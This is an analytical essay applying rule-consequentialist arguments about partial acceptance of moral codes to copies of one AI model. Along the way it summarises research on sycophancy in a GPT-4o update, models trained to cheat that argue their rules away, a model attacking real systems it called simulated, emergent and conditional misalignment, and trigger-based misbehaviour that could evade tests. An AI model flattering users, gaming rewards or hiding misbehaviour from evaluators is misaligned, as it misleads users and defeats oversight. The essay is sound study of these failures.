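Real results fall between the extremes. Mustahsan and colleagues ran questions up to 64 times each and found correlations of 0.30 to 0.77 on a test of research tasks, depending on the model and the difficulty. They point out that two agents could each be right 73 percent of the time, one with a correlation of 0.66 and the other with 0.30. In *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, differences between scenarios explained from almost none to 31 percent of the variance. On all nine measures, results varied more between runs of the same scenario than between scenarios. In *AgentLens* (2026), a coding model attempted 32 tasks five times each. It passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other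 16, yet its overall score hardly changed from one round to the next.

Mustahsan and colleagues found that 8 to 16 runs per question were enough for structured tasks, but complex reasoning needed at least 32. The evaluator should also include several paraphrases of each scenario. If copies fail only under one exact wording, they will rarely fail together by accident, because few of them will receive that wording. But if they fail under every paraphrase, everyone who brings them that kind of problem will get the same failure.

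The calculation assumes that copies given the same input act independently. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*. They simulated runs in which a model had fixed preferences among the answers to each question but drew each answer independently. For five open models, the simulation reproduced nearly all of the agreement found in groups of runs whose most common answer was wrong. For GPT-4.1, it reproduced 81 to 93 percent on science questions and 59 to 78 percent on mathematics problems. The GPT-4.1 data came from a different source, so the way the runs were collected may explain the remainder.

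### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Such a test measures only the behavior the evaluator thought to test. OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o on April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI later blamed a combination of training changes that had each seemed beneficial. One of them rewarded responses that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The model did well on the usual tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead with the release. None of the tests before release tracked sycophancy,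 so running them more often would not have helped.

By Sunday the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night, which it says was meant to reduce much of the harm quickly, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Because the copies shared their weights and the core of their instructions, the company could correct them all as quickly as it had made them worse, which no one can do for a generation of badly taught children.

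The episode is good evidence that a training fault reaches every copy, but not that every copy misbehaved all the time. OpenAI does not say what share of responses were sycophantic. It does say that ChatGPT's memory of a user's earlier conversations worsened the problem in some cases, so some users probably got more flattery than others.

If a training fault is possible, even copies with unrelated inputs are correlated from the evaluator's point of view. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that a new version breaks a rule on 1 percent of occasions, and a 10 percent chance that it does so on 71 percent. The average is again 8 percent. But learning that one copy broke the rule is strong evidence that the version is the bad one, and therefore that other copies will break the rule too. The correlation between any two copies is 0.6. Repeated runs on representative inputs would soon show which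 version the company had, which would remove the correlation from this source except for behavior that nobody had tested.

### Errors that different models share

The evidence suggests that mixing models from several developers does less to prevent joint failure than one might hope. Kim and colleagues found that when two models were both wrong on a question from one large multiple-choice set, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, below the best single model's 90.5 percent, even though at least one model was right on 98.4 percent.

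Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why a lower correlation may not help much. If two models have error rates p₁ and p₂ on false claims, and their errors have correlation ρ, the probability that both accept a false claim is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

When the researchers read the models' verdicts from their internal activity, the correlation between errors was 0.36 for models in the same family and 0.26 for models in different families. If two models are each wrong 8 percent of the time, choosing them from different families would lower the rate at which both are wrong from 3.3 to 2.6 percent, compared with 0.64 percent if their errors were independent. This gain could disappear if the model from the other family were even slightly less accurate. In the actual tests, switching to a different family made no consistent difference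 to how often both models accepted a false claim.

Some of the reported similarities are less impressive than they look. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. But the human figures come from earlier research, so the comparison is rough. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) describes 25 models giving strikingly similar responses to open-ended requests. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that the paper compared these with responses to unrelated requests, and any two answers to the same request will have something in common. Some extra similarity remained after they allowed for this, and they leave open whether the effect is real.

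Within a single model, errors may become rarer and more alike as the model improves. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) compared the same models with step-by-step reasoning on and off, leaving the weights unchanged. With reasoning on, the chance that two wrong answers to the same question were identical rose in all ten comparisons of this kind, including from 65 to 77 percent on one set of hard science questions. Reasoning also reduced the share of problems that most runs got wrong, from 37 to 14 percent on average. Asking more copies does little to correct the errors that remain. By the formula in *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), eight attempts whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to only 2.6 independent ones.

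### How far separate inputs keep copies apart

Most of these studies gave every model or copy the same question, which exaggerates how alike copies are in ordinary use. In *Thoughts on Claude's Constitution*, Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, stresses that copies will have separate contexts and no shared memory, "at least in the foreseeable future". Many exist only briefly, to do one part of a task whose purpose they do not know. A copy that makes a mistake in one customer's accounts cannot pass it on to a copy working for someone else.

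Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, tested how much separate inputs help. They made four separate calls to the same model, either GPT-6 Sol or Gemini 3.8 Flash, and each call had to decide, without communicating with the others, whether to participate in an activity. The group did best when about a third participated. Each prompt also contained an identifier, a long random number unrelated to the task. When every call had its own identifier, the groups did about as well as if their members had chosen independently. When all four calls shared an identifier, 91 percent of GPT-6 Sol's groups and 88 percent of Gemini's were unanimous, compared with the roughly 20 percent expected from independent choices.

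Both models tended to participate when the identifier was a low number. The published results imply a correlation of 0.8 to 0.9 between calls that shared an identifier, and about zero between calls that did not. But calls with different identifiers could still act alike if the identifiers were similar. Identifiers created in the same millisecond began with the same digits, which made them all low, and more than 90 percent of the calls participated. Telling the calls to choose randomly and independently reduced the agreement among those that shared an identifier but did not eliminate it.

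Barak's point is therefore a reason to expect low correlation only where the inputs are unrelated. Copies that work together often read the same files and messages. If half the copies in the cheating experiments described earlier had read the sentence of acceptance and the other half had read an empty record, two copies with the same record would have a correlation of about 0.2.

### Choosing a correlation

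The following ranges are judgments based on this evidence. They apply to copies that run on the same weights.

| Kind of failure | Copies in the same situation | Copies in unrelated situations |
|---|---|---|
| Chance slips, such as not finishing a long task | 0 to 0.3 | About 0 |
| Mistakes on hard questions | 0.3 to 0.8 | About 0 |
| Misconduct set off by an instruction or a shared record | 0.2 to 0.95 | About 0 |
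| A training fault that tests have not ruled out | Up to 1 | Up to 1 |

The first three rows assume that the evaluator knows the model's disposition. To get the correlation across the whole population, the evaluator multiplies the correlation among copies in the same situation by the chance that two randomly chosen copies are in the same situation. Suppose one operator runs a fifth of all copies under the same instructions and the rest have unrelated inputs. The chance that two random copies both belong to that operator is 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent. If the correlation among the operator's copies is 0.9, the correlation across the population is 0.9 × 0.04 = 0.036. With average compliance of 90 percent and a very large number of copies, the variance formula gives a standard deviation of 5.7 percentage points.

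That figure can change within minutes. If a false report of an emergency reached every copy at once, they would all be in the same situation. The correlation could then be as high as 0.9, which would give a standard deviation of 28 points.

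## Specifying what happens where the code is not accepted

A code's value at 90 percent acceptance depends partly on what the other 10 percent do. Smith pointed out in 2010 that rule consequentialists had mostly overlooked this, and argued that it is fatal to any version of the theory that assumes less than full acceptance. (Smith's other objection in the same paper is about conditional rules, whose instructions depend on what other agents are doing.)

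There are countless ways to reject a code. Smith's example is a code that requires people to repay all their debts. One rejecter might repay every debt except those that would leave him destitute, and so would nearly always act like an accepter. Others might repay late, repay double as a point of honor, kill inconvenient creditors, or follow no code and act on whim. In the Stanford entry, Hooker agrees that the differences matter, because society needs less enforcement if the remaining 10 percent hold a very similar code than if they hold codes that clash dramatically with the majority's.

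Smith says that finding out what those who reject the code would do "seems like an insurmountable hurdle". A theorist could instead stipulate what they do, for example by assuming that they pursue their own interests or follow the prevailing morality. Smith sees no good reason to choose either assumption, and shows that the choice can determine which code is best.

### Smith's two-agent example

Two agents have the same three options, but one accepts the code and the other rejects it. Act A, which code C\*\* requires, is worth 90 units to society and best serves the agent's own interests. Act B, which code C\* requires, is worth 100. Act C, which the prevailing morality requires, is worth only 10. A rejecter who visibly breaks the code suffers disapproval, a loss of 25 units, and every rejecter feels guilt, a loss of 5.

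| What the rejecter does | Value of code C\* | Value of code C\*\* |
|---|---|---|
| Pursues self-interest (act A) | 100 + 90 − 30 = 160 | 90 + 90 − 5 = 175 |
| Follows prevailing morality (act C) | 100 + 10 − 30 = 80 | 90 + 10 − 30 = 70 |

C\*\* is better if rejecters are selfish, but C\* is better if they are conventional. Disapproval causes this reversal, because a selfish rejecter of C\*\* does what C\*\* requires anyway, so nobody disapproves. Without the 25 units for disapproval, C\* would be ahead by 10 in both rows.

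### Yeo's reply

In *A Reply to Smith*, Yeo (2017) argues that evaluators can treat uncertainty about rejecters like any other uncertainty. Evaluators list the possible patterns of rejection, estimate the probability of each, and calculate each code's expected value. In Smith's example, if q is the probability that the rejecter is selfish, C\* is worth 160q + 80(1 − q) and C\*\* is worth 175q + 70(1 − q), so C\*\* is the better code if q is greater than 0.4.

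Yeo suggests estimating such probabilities from experiments. If that proves impossible, the evaluator could use maximin, choosing the code whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Yeo adds that Smith's argument would also imply that nobody can evaluate a smoking ban, since legislators do not know how many violators will pay the fine and how many will go to jail. Few philosophers draw that conclusion.

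Yeo is right that ignorance about rejecters doesn't leave a code without an expected value. But the evaluator has to value each combination of accepters and rejecters as a whole, rather than calculate the value of each group's conduct separately and add the two, as Yeo would. In Smith's example, the same selfish act contributes 60 units under C\* and 85 under C\*\*, because the reaction to it depends on what the accepters believe.

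The comparison with laws is weaker. A legislature usually changes one law at a time, and can often look at places that already have the new one. A rule consequentialist has to compare whole moral codes, including some that no society has ever taught. Yeo's experiments would put volunteers in an invented situation and tell them to follow a code, which would reveal little about people who grew up with a code and came to reject it. Maximin doesn't help much, since some people might turn murderous under any code. For human beings, Yeo shows that the calculation is possible in principle, but the evaluator has only very rough probabilities to use.

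Some rule consequentialists prefer to ask what would happen if a society taught the code to everyone, with mixed success. According to the Stanford entry, this saves them from choosing a precise acceptance rate. But the value of teaching a code still depends on what people do when the teaching fails.

### When all the copies reject the code together

Smith remarks in a note that it would be arbitrary to assume that everyone who rejects the code does the same thing, since people would more naturally do different things. The assumption is accurate for copies of one model, because they all share whatever flawed disposition a failed training run produces.

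The harm from rejection is less predictable when the rejecters are copies of one model, because they all reject the code in the same way. Suppose a rejecter usually does 1 unit of harm but has a 1 in 100 chance of doing 1,000. Among 100,000 people who reject the code independently, about 1,000 will be of the worse kind, and the total harm will be close to 1.1 million units. If 100,000 copies reject it together, there is a 99 percent chance of 100,000 units of harm and a 1 percent chance of 100 million. The expected harm is the same in both cases. However, surveying the human rejecters would show how common the worse kind is, while surveying the copies would not, because they all come from a single training run.

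Smith's reversal also disappears if the two agents are copies, because either both accept the code or both reject it, so there is never an accepter to disapprove of a rejecter. If training works, C\* is worth 200 and C\*\* is worth 180. If failure were equally likely for both codes and always produced the same acts, it would add the same amount to the expected value of each, and C\* would be better whether those acts were selfish or conventional. Failure can therefore change the ranking only if its likelihood or the acts it produces differ between the codes. So the evaluator has to specify, for each code separately, what failed training would probably produce.

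Suppose a code requires that copies keeping companies' accounts report every error they find. Failed training might produce copies that nearly follow the code, reporting all but the most trivial errors. It might produce copies that follow only the letter of the code, reporting everything they class as an error but finding reasons to class embarrassing entries as something else. Or it might produce copies that falsify the accounts.

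### Near misses and codes followed in letter only

Some evidence suggests that incomplete moral training can still produce roughly the intended result. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* describes training versions of a small model, which had previously learned only to be helpful, on four constitutions: consequentialist, Kantian, virtue-based, and one that made the model subordinate to humanity. Versions that saw safety examples about only harassment or only illegal acts also became safer in other areas, and tended to endorse moral statements that fitted their constitution. But the constitutions that produced the safest models after broad training were not always the best after narrow training, so what a model learns from incomplete training may depend on the code.

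Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, provide evidence that models can still refer to a code after they stop obeying it. They taught a small open model three constitutions with the same five rules but different reasons for following them. In further training, they rewarded the models for breaking a rule, either by giving harmful help or by cheating on programming tasks. The models learned to do both. In 92 percent of the harmful answers, the model's written reasoning included an argument that its rules did not apply, compared with 34 percent for the original model after the same rewards.

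A model like this can still state its code correctly but lacks the dispositions that acceptance requires. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that training with conflicting rewards may have contributed to recent incidents, including one in which a Claude model kept attacking real computer systems after arguing that they were simulated.

The failure in their experiment was limited. On a different kind of task, the models trained on a constitution and then rewarded for cheating on programming tasks still cheated about half as often as the original model, and extreme misconduct stayed close to zero. Results were similar whether a constitution gave no reason for its rules, said that they applied because the constitution assigned them, or derived them from loyalty to America. This suggests that a code's stated justification may affect how it fails less than one might expect, although the researchers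 trained only one model on each constitution.

### Emergent misalignment

The evidence for much worse failures comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model to misbehave in one narrow way can make it misbehave in many others. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw, without any comment or warning. The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time. It also gave harmful or hostile answers 20 percent of the time to eight questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Some answers praised Nazi ideology or asserted that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o never gave harmful or hostile answers to these questions, while the newer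 GPT-4.1 gave them about 50 percent of the time after the same fine-tuning.

Training on secure code did not have this effect. In these tests, training on the same insecure code also did not have it when the user in each example had asked for the code, for instance for educational purposes. The researchers therefore suspect that the model responds to the intention the examples suggest as well as to their content. They got similar results by training GPT-4o on number sequences from a model that had been told to be evil. Many of these sequences included numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

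In these experiments, researchers chose bad examples on purpose rather than trying and failing to teach a moral code. The results are still relevant to failed training because they show how far a narrow fault can spread. If a developer accidentally rewarded one kind of dishonesty, the model might become dishonest in other ways too.

The ways models go wrong may be fewer than Smith's ways of rejecting a code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on four unrelated kinds of bad data involved the same small set of patterns in a model's internal activity, and that these patterns existed before the fine-tuning. Blocking them during fine-tuning reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero. Adding them to a model with no bad training raised the rate to as much as 45.4 percent.

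Failures with the same cause can still differ in important ways. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and measured changes in eight kinds of misbehavior. They scored each change as a fraction of the largest possible increase, so a rise from 50 to 75 percent counts as 0.5. When two fine-tuned models had the same overall rate on Betley's eight questions, the largest difference between them on any one behavior was typically 0.28. In Gemma 4 31B, deception rose by 0.425 while most other behaviors hardly changed. An evaluator who knows only the overall rate could easily miss a failure like that.

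Emergent misalignment also often doesn't occur. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein 2026) repeated the insecure-code experiment on 12 open models, training each twice with different random seeds. Only two models became misaligned both times, and three others did once. In 71 percent of the cases where misalignment appeared, stopping the training early would have avoided it while preserving at least 90 percent of what the model had learned about the task. Betley and colleagues had doubted that early stopping would work, based on experiments with one model.

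Schreiber and Goldstein also note that Betley's eight questions were selected from those that produced interesting behavior. GPT-4o's rate was 20 percent on those questions but 6 percent on a set of 48 fixed in advance. In Domingues and colleagues' tests, the recent Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed, possibly because the fine-tuning method modified fewer parts of that model.

The same code and training method can produce different failed dispositions with different seeds, so the evaluator needs a probability for each disposition, as Yeo proposed for human rejecters.

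### What testing can reveal

Developers are much better placed to estimate these probabilities than Smith's theorists were. They can train several models on each candidate code, deliberately introduce faults into the training, and observe the results. This is close to the experiment Yeo wanted, except that it uses the agents the code is for.

Some failures may be predictable before training. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity before narrow fine-tuning could help predict which questions it would later answer badly. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) describes a similar project for constitutions. The project measures how training a model on one value changes its adherence to others and tries to predict the effect in advance.

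A developer can also test the finished model and keep it off the market if it fails. Most obvious failures should therefore never reach the public, so the evaluator should worry mainly about failures that tests miss.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can do well on standard questions and still give misaligned answers when the prompt changes. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and harmless conversations. Even when 90 percent of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4 percent of the time. When it was told to format its answers like computer code, the rate rose to 25 percent. With the same formatting instruction, the rate was still 22.3 percent when only 20 percent of the mixture was insecure code.

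Innocent-looking prompts can trigger such behavior. In another experiment, a model was trained on recipes, 20 percent of which were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient. It gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but when a question mentioned a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned. Even after further training on 10,000 harmless examples, models trained on insecure code could still misbehave when a prompt resembled their original training data. The same was true of GPT-4.1 after training on insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes, although this training had seemed safe in the earlier tests.

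With a failure like this, copies that chat with customers might comply almost perfectly while those that write software misbehave together. A developer who tested only the chat copies would wrongly conclude that training had worked.

A model might recognize that it is being tested. Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning can produce models that misbehave only when a user's message contains a particular trigger. If the trigger were a sign that a session was not a test, the model would pass every test that lacked that sign. More realistic tests reduce this danger, but a developer cannot be sure that no difference from ordinary use remains.

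A calculation with invented numbers shows how testing changes what the evaluator has to specify. Suppose training has an 8 percent chance of producing an obvious failure, a 2 percent chance of producing a hidden one, and a 90 percent chance of working. Tests catch 95 percent of obvious failures and 10 percent of hidden ones, and never reject a good model. The probabilities of passing are then:

- With the intended disposition: 90 percent
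- With an obvious failure: 8 × 0.05 = 0.4 percent
- With a hidden failure: 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 percent

A model that passes has a 2.4 percent chance (2.2/92.2) of being a failure, compared with 10 percent before the tests. But hidden failures make up 82 percent of the remaining risk, up from 20 percent. An evaluator who kept the original mixture of failures and only lowered their total probability would give far too much weight to models that behave badly everywhere. Once a model has passed, the more likely failures are near misses, rules the model has learned to argue away, and serious misconduct in situations nobody thought to test.

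## Choosing how to weigh different acceptance levels

A code's value varies with its acceptance rate, and rule consequentialists disagree about which values should count. Let V(a) be a code's expected value when a share a of the population accepts it. Smith calls the full set of these values, from 0 to 100 percent acceptance, the code's acceptance profile. Each proposal in the debate turns the profile into a single score, and the ideal code is the one with the highest score.

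An invented example shows how the choice of score affects copies of one model. Code A requires a copy to get a person's approval before any important decision. Code B lets copies act alone, so companies stop employing people to approve decisions. Code A is worth 100 units at both 90 and 100 percent acceptance, because the people who give approval can stop most of the harm a few rejecters might do. Code B is worth 120 units if every copy accepts it, because nobody spends time on approvals, but only 90 if one copy in ten rejects it, because nobody checks their decisions.

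### Scores that use one level

Hooker's fixed rate gives each code the score V(0.9), so code A wins by 100 to 90. Hooker took the number from Brandt, but Brandt warned against pressing too hard for an exact answer about how widely a rational person wants a moral code to be accepted. Critics object that the fixed rate is arbitrary and that it uses too little of the profile. Tobia, in *Rule Consequentialism and the Problem of Partial Acceptance*, points out that the best code at 90 percent may be worth less than another code would be at 95 or 83 percent.

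In 2016, Teemu Toppinen proposed judging codes at 100 percent acceptance after all, so that a code's score is V(1). On this "top rate", code B wins by 120 to 100. Toppinen has to answer the old objections to assuming universal acceptance, such as Perl's example of the pacifist rule that works perfectly where there are no attackers. According to *From Compliance, to Acceptance, to Teaching* (2020), by Timothy Miller, Toppinen's answer relies on "robustly demanding goods", which depend on what would happen in other circumstances as well as on what actually happens. Friendship is a standard example, since someone who would desert you in trouble is not much of a friend, even if trouble never comes. Similarly, a society whose members would defend each other might be better than one whose members would not, even if nobody ever attacks.

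This answer suits AI models fairly well. A model's disposition includes its responses to situations that never arise, and a developer can test many of those responses. Tobia's objection that 100 percent acceptance is unlikely also doesn't apply to copies of one model, because successful training normally produces it. But assuming 100 percent acceptance leaves out what happens if training fails.

Smith's own proposal, the optimum rate, judges each code by its highest value at any acceptance level. Smith imagines one generation deciding what to teach the next. The teachers can influence how many pupils accept a code, for instance by using harsher methods, but these methods have drawbacks. Beyond some point, winning over more pupils does more harm than good, so many codes have their highest value below 100 percent acceptance. In Smith's illustration, code E is better than code F at 100 percent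 acceptance, but F's highest value, at about 75 percent, is greater than E's, at about 80 percent. Smith concludes that the teachers should choose F and aim for 75 percent.

The obvious objection to judging each code at its optimum acceptance rate is that actual acceptance might miss that rate. Tobia describes a code that is only slightly better than its rivals, and only when roughly 55 to 65 percent of people accept it. Another code does better at nearly every other level and seems the safer choice, but this method favors the first because its peak is slightly higher.

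Smith's reason for expecting a peak below 100 percent doesn't apply to copies, since loading the same weights onto another machine requires no extra teaching. With a single model, the only possible levels are also zero and 100 percent. A code will therefore normally have its best value at 100 percent, so using the optimum rate gives the same result as using the top rate.

### Averages over many levels

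Ridge's variable rate uses the whole profile. It gives each code the average of V(a) over every level from 0 to 100 percent, with equal weight for each. Hooker and Fletcher object that a single extreme value can distort the average. They illustrate this with a simplified profile of three levels (the names of the codes are added here):

| Acceptance rate | Steady code | Erratic code |
|---|---|---|
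| 100% | 100 | 323 |
| 50% | 100 | −10 |
| 1% | 100 | −10 |
| Average | 100 | 101 |

The erratic code wins by 101 to 100, although it is much worse at two of the three levels. Winning this way would be harder with more levels. If the average covered all 101 whole percentages, and the erratic code were worth −10 at every level except the top one, it would have to be worth more than 11,100 at the top level to win.

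Hooker and Fletcher call the result unattractive "unless we happen to know that there is 100% acceptance". For copies of one model, an evaluator may come close to knowing this. If training has a 90% chance of success and the erratic code is worth −10 when no copy accepts it, the code's expected value is 0.9 × 323 − 0.1 × 10 = 289.7, far above the steady code's 100. The erratic code remains the better choice as long as training's chance of success is above about one in three. So its value at 100% acceptance, which distorts the average for people, matters most for copies.

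Hooker and Fletcher suggest that Ridge could leave out acceptance levels that cannot occur, though they think one extreme value could still distort the result. For copies, this amendment leaves only zero and 100 percent. It also answers their objection that comparing just three codes would take more than 300 calculations, because each code now needs only two. However, giving the two levels equal weight amounts to assuming that training is as likely to fail as to succeed.

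Tobia's main criticism of Ridge is that some levels are more likely than others, and an equal average throws this information away. (Tobia also asks why Ridge uses the mean and not, say, the median.) Tobia therefore weights each level by its probability p(a), which can differ from code to code:

Score = the sum of p(a) × V(a) over all levels a

The other scores are special cases of this one. As Tobia notes, Ridge's average gives every level the same probability, and Smith's maximum gives the right answer if the best level is certain to occur. By the same reasoning, the fixed rate is correct if acceptance is certain to be 90 percent, and the top rate is correct if it is certain to be 100 percent.

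Tobia considers three objections to the weighted score:

- **It demands too much knowledge and calculation.** Tobia replies that expected values exist to deal with ignorance, and that people can divide the work, since nobody has to discover the ideal code alone.
- **It may pass over the code with the highest possible value.** Tobia replies that an ideal code for the real world should have good probable results, not a small chance of wonderful ones.
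- **An unlikely but extreme value could still decide the result.** Tobia accepts this but thinks it is right, because the value counts only in proportion to its probability.

The first reply is stronger for copies than for people. An evaluator of a human code has to assign a probability to each of a hundred acceptance levels, with hardly any evidence about most of them. For copies of one model, the evaluator needs only the probability that the model accepts the code, and test results provide direct evidence about that. The hard part is estimating what the model would do if it failed to accept the code.

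### Why copies can reverse the result

Suppose training has a 90 percent chance of success with either code, and a failed model is useless but harmless, so failure is worth 0. Code A's weighted score is then 0.9 × 100 = 90, and code B's is 0.9 × 120 = 108. Code B therefore scores higher, although code A did under the fixed rate.

If a million agents were taught independently, the share who accept would stay very close to 90 percent, as shown earlier. The weighted score would be almost exactly V(0.9), and A would win under both methods. For human beings, the weighted score can therefore support Hooker's verdict. With copies, the weighted score becomes 0.9 × V(1) + 0.1 × V(0), which equals V(0.9) only if every additional accepter adds the same value.

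Neither code in the example meets that condition. If each accepter added the same value, code A would be worth 90 at 90 percent acceptance, but it is worth 100 because human approval limits the damage done by scattered rejecters. Code B would be worth 108 but is worth 90, because a few rejecters do a lot of damage when nobody is checking. Using the fixed rate therefore favors A for coping better with a minority of rejecters. Copies of one model never produce such a minority, so this advantage has no value for them.

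But failed copies may not be harmless. Suppose failure is worth −50 under code A, where people still catch most of the harm, and −1,000 under code B, where the copies act alone. The weighted scores are now:

- Code A: 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 50 = 85
- Code B: 0.9 × 120 − 0.1 × 1,000 = 8

The fixed rate also favors A, but only by coincidence, since it gives the same scores as before. It allows for scattered individual rejection, which does not occur among the copies, but leaves out the possibility that all of them fail to accept the rule together.

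| Method | If failure is harmless | If failure is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rate | A wins, 100 to 90 | A wins, 100 to 90 |
| Top rate or optimum rate | B wins, 120 to 100 | B wins, 120 to 100 |
| Equal average of the two possible levels | B wins, 60 to 50 | A wins, 25 to −440 |
| Weighted by probability | B wins, 108 to 90 | A wins, 85 to 8 |

When failure is harmful, code B has a higher weighted score than code A only if training has more than a 97.9 percent chance of success. The chance of success may also differ between the codes. Even if failure is harmless, B has a lower weighted score than A if B's chance of success is below 75 percent and A's is still 90 percent.

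Using several models brings intermediate levels back. Suppose half the copies run on one model and half on another, and training succeeds or fails independently for each. There is then an 81 percent chance that both halves accept the code, an 18 percent chance that one does, and a 1 percent chance that neither does. If code A is worth 80 at 50 percent acceptance and code B is worth 0, the scores are:

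- Code A: 0.81 × 100 + 0.18 × 80 − 0.01 × 50 = 94.9
- Code B: 0.81 × 120 + 0.18 × 0 − 0.01 × 1,000 = 87.2

Code B gains most from the change because total failure is now ten times less likely. But this is the best case, because different models share many faults, and the chance that both fail would probably be higher than 1 percent.

### Calculating the rate from the training

All these methods begin with acceptance rates that apply to a code as a whole. Miller (2015), in *Solving Rule-Consequentialism's Acceptance Rate Problem*, objects that acceptance varies from rule to rule. More people might accept a rule against murder, for example, than a rule requiring generosity. Miller would specify how a society teaches and enforces a code, and then calculate how far people would accept and comply with each rule. Miller calls a code together with its methods of teaching and enforcement an "expanded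 code", and an ideal code is one that belongs to an expanded code of the highest value.

This has an advantage for copies, because Miller gives acceptance and compliance equal consideration and copies often have one without the other. *From Compliance, to Acceptance, to Teaching* adds that enforcement can make people comply with rules they do not accept. A company can likewise block certain actions by its copies, whatever their dispositions.

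Tobia argues that Miller has only moved the problem. A teaching method doesn't guarantee any particular acceptance rate, so someone still has to decide whether to judge an expanded code by its value at the best rate, its average value over all rates or something else. As noted earlier, society also may not use the intended method.

Tobia illustrates the second point with four codes and four methods. The version below uses Tobia's values and probabilities, but its methods are ways of training a model. Method 1 is the training the developer intends. The other three are training that might happen instead if, for example, some graders misread the code or a software error dropped part of the training data.

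| | Method 1 (60% likely) | Method 2 (20%) | Method 3 (10%) | Method 4 (10%) | Plain average | Highest value | Weighted average | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 9 | **5** | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| Code 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 2 | 4 | **10** | 2.8 | 2 |
| Code 3 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 4.5 | 8 | **6.4** | 2 |
| Code 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | **4** |

Each code is best on a different one of the four criteria. Code 1 has the highest plain average, mainly because it is worth 9 under a method that has only a 10 percent chance of being used. Code 2 has the highest single value, 10 under one unlikely method, but is worth 2 under all the others. Code 3, which does well under the intended training, has the highest weighted average. Code 4 has the best worst case.

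If different schools used the four methods in proportion to the probabilities, a society that adopted code 3 might actually get about 6.4 units. A developer who trains one model gets 8, 6 or 2, with a 20 percent chance of 2.

Developers have one advantage over Tobia's teachers. They choose the training themselves and software carries it out, so the actual method should usually be close to the intended one. Tobia's other objection is more serious for them, because the same training can produce different dispositions with a different random seed. An evaluator could treat the four methods as four dispositions that training might produce, and the arithmetic would be the same.

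Developers can also discard a model and try again, which makes Smith's optimum rate useful in a way it isn't when teachers have only one attempt. Suppose tests always reveal which of the four dispositions a model has. A developer who wants the 10 units from code 2 will need ten attempts on average, while one who wants the 8 units from code 3 will need fewer than two. Code 2 is the better choice if each attempt reduces the net benefit by less than 0.24 units.

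This depends heavily on the tests. Suppose retraining is free but the tests wrongly accept 5 percent of the models that have one of the other dispositions. With code 2, models with the desired disposition are so rare that 31 percent of the accepted models will have a different one, which lowers the code's expected value to 7.5. With code 3, only 3 percent will, and the expected value is 7.9. So even with a fairly good test, code 3, the weighted average's choice, can still be better.

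In *From Compliance, to Acceptance, to Teaching*, Miller replies to Tobia that the search for the best way to choose under uncertainty has become a distraction. Miller thinks rule consequentialists should pay more attention to where in the theory they place their assumptions, and doubts that one criterion will suit every choice, even among choices of the same kind. For copies, Miller is right that assumptions about training are better than assumptions about acceptance, since a developer controls the training and can study its results. But the table shows that the evaluator still needs a criterion to choose between the four codes.

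### Whether training is teaching

Some rule consequentialists go further and ask which code it would be best to teach. *How should utilitarians think about the future?* (Mulgan 2017) focuses on what moral code we should teach the next generation. Dale Miller (not Timothy Miller) supposes that everyone receives the same moral education. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy formulates the view, the ideal code is the one with the highest expected value if a society teaches it to everyone except people with significant cognitive or motivational deficits.

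For human beings, this is a thought experiment, since no one can teach a single code to an entire generation. An AI developer does something very similar when it writes a code, trains a model on it and runs copies of that model, all of which have had exactly the same training. Dale Miller's version fits this case especially well, because he prefers to look for the best code for a particular social group rather than for all humanity, and the copies of one model could be such a group.

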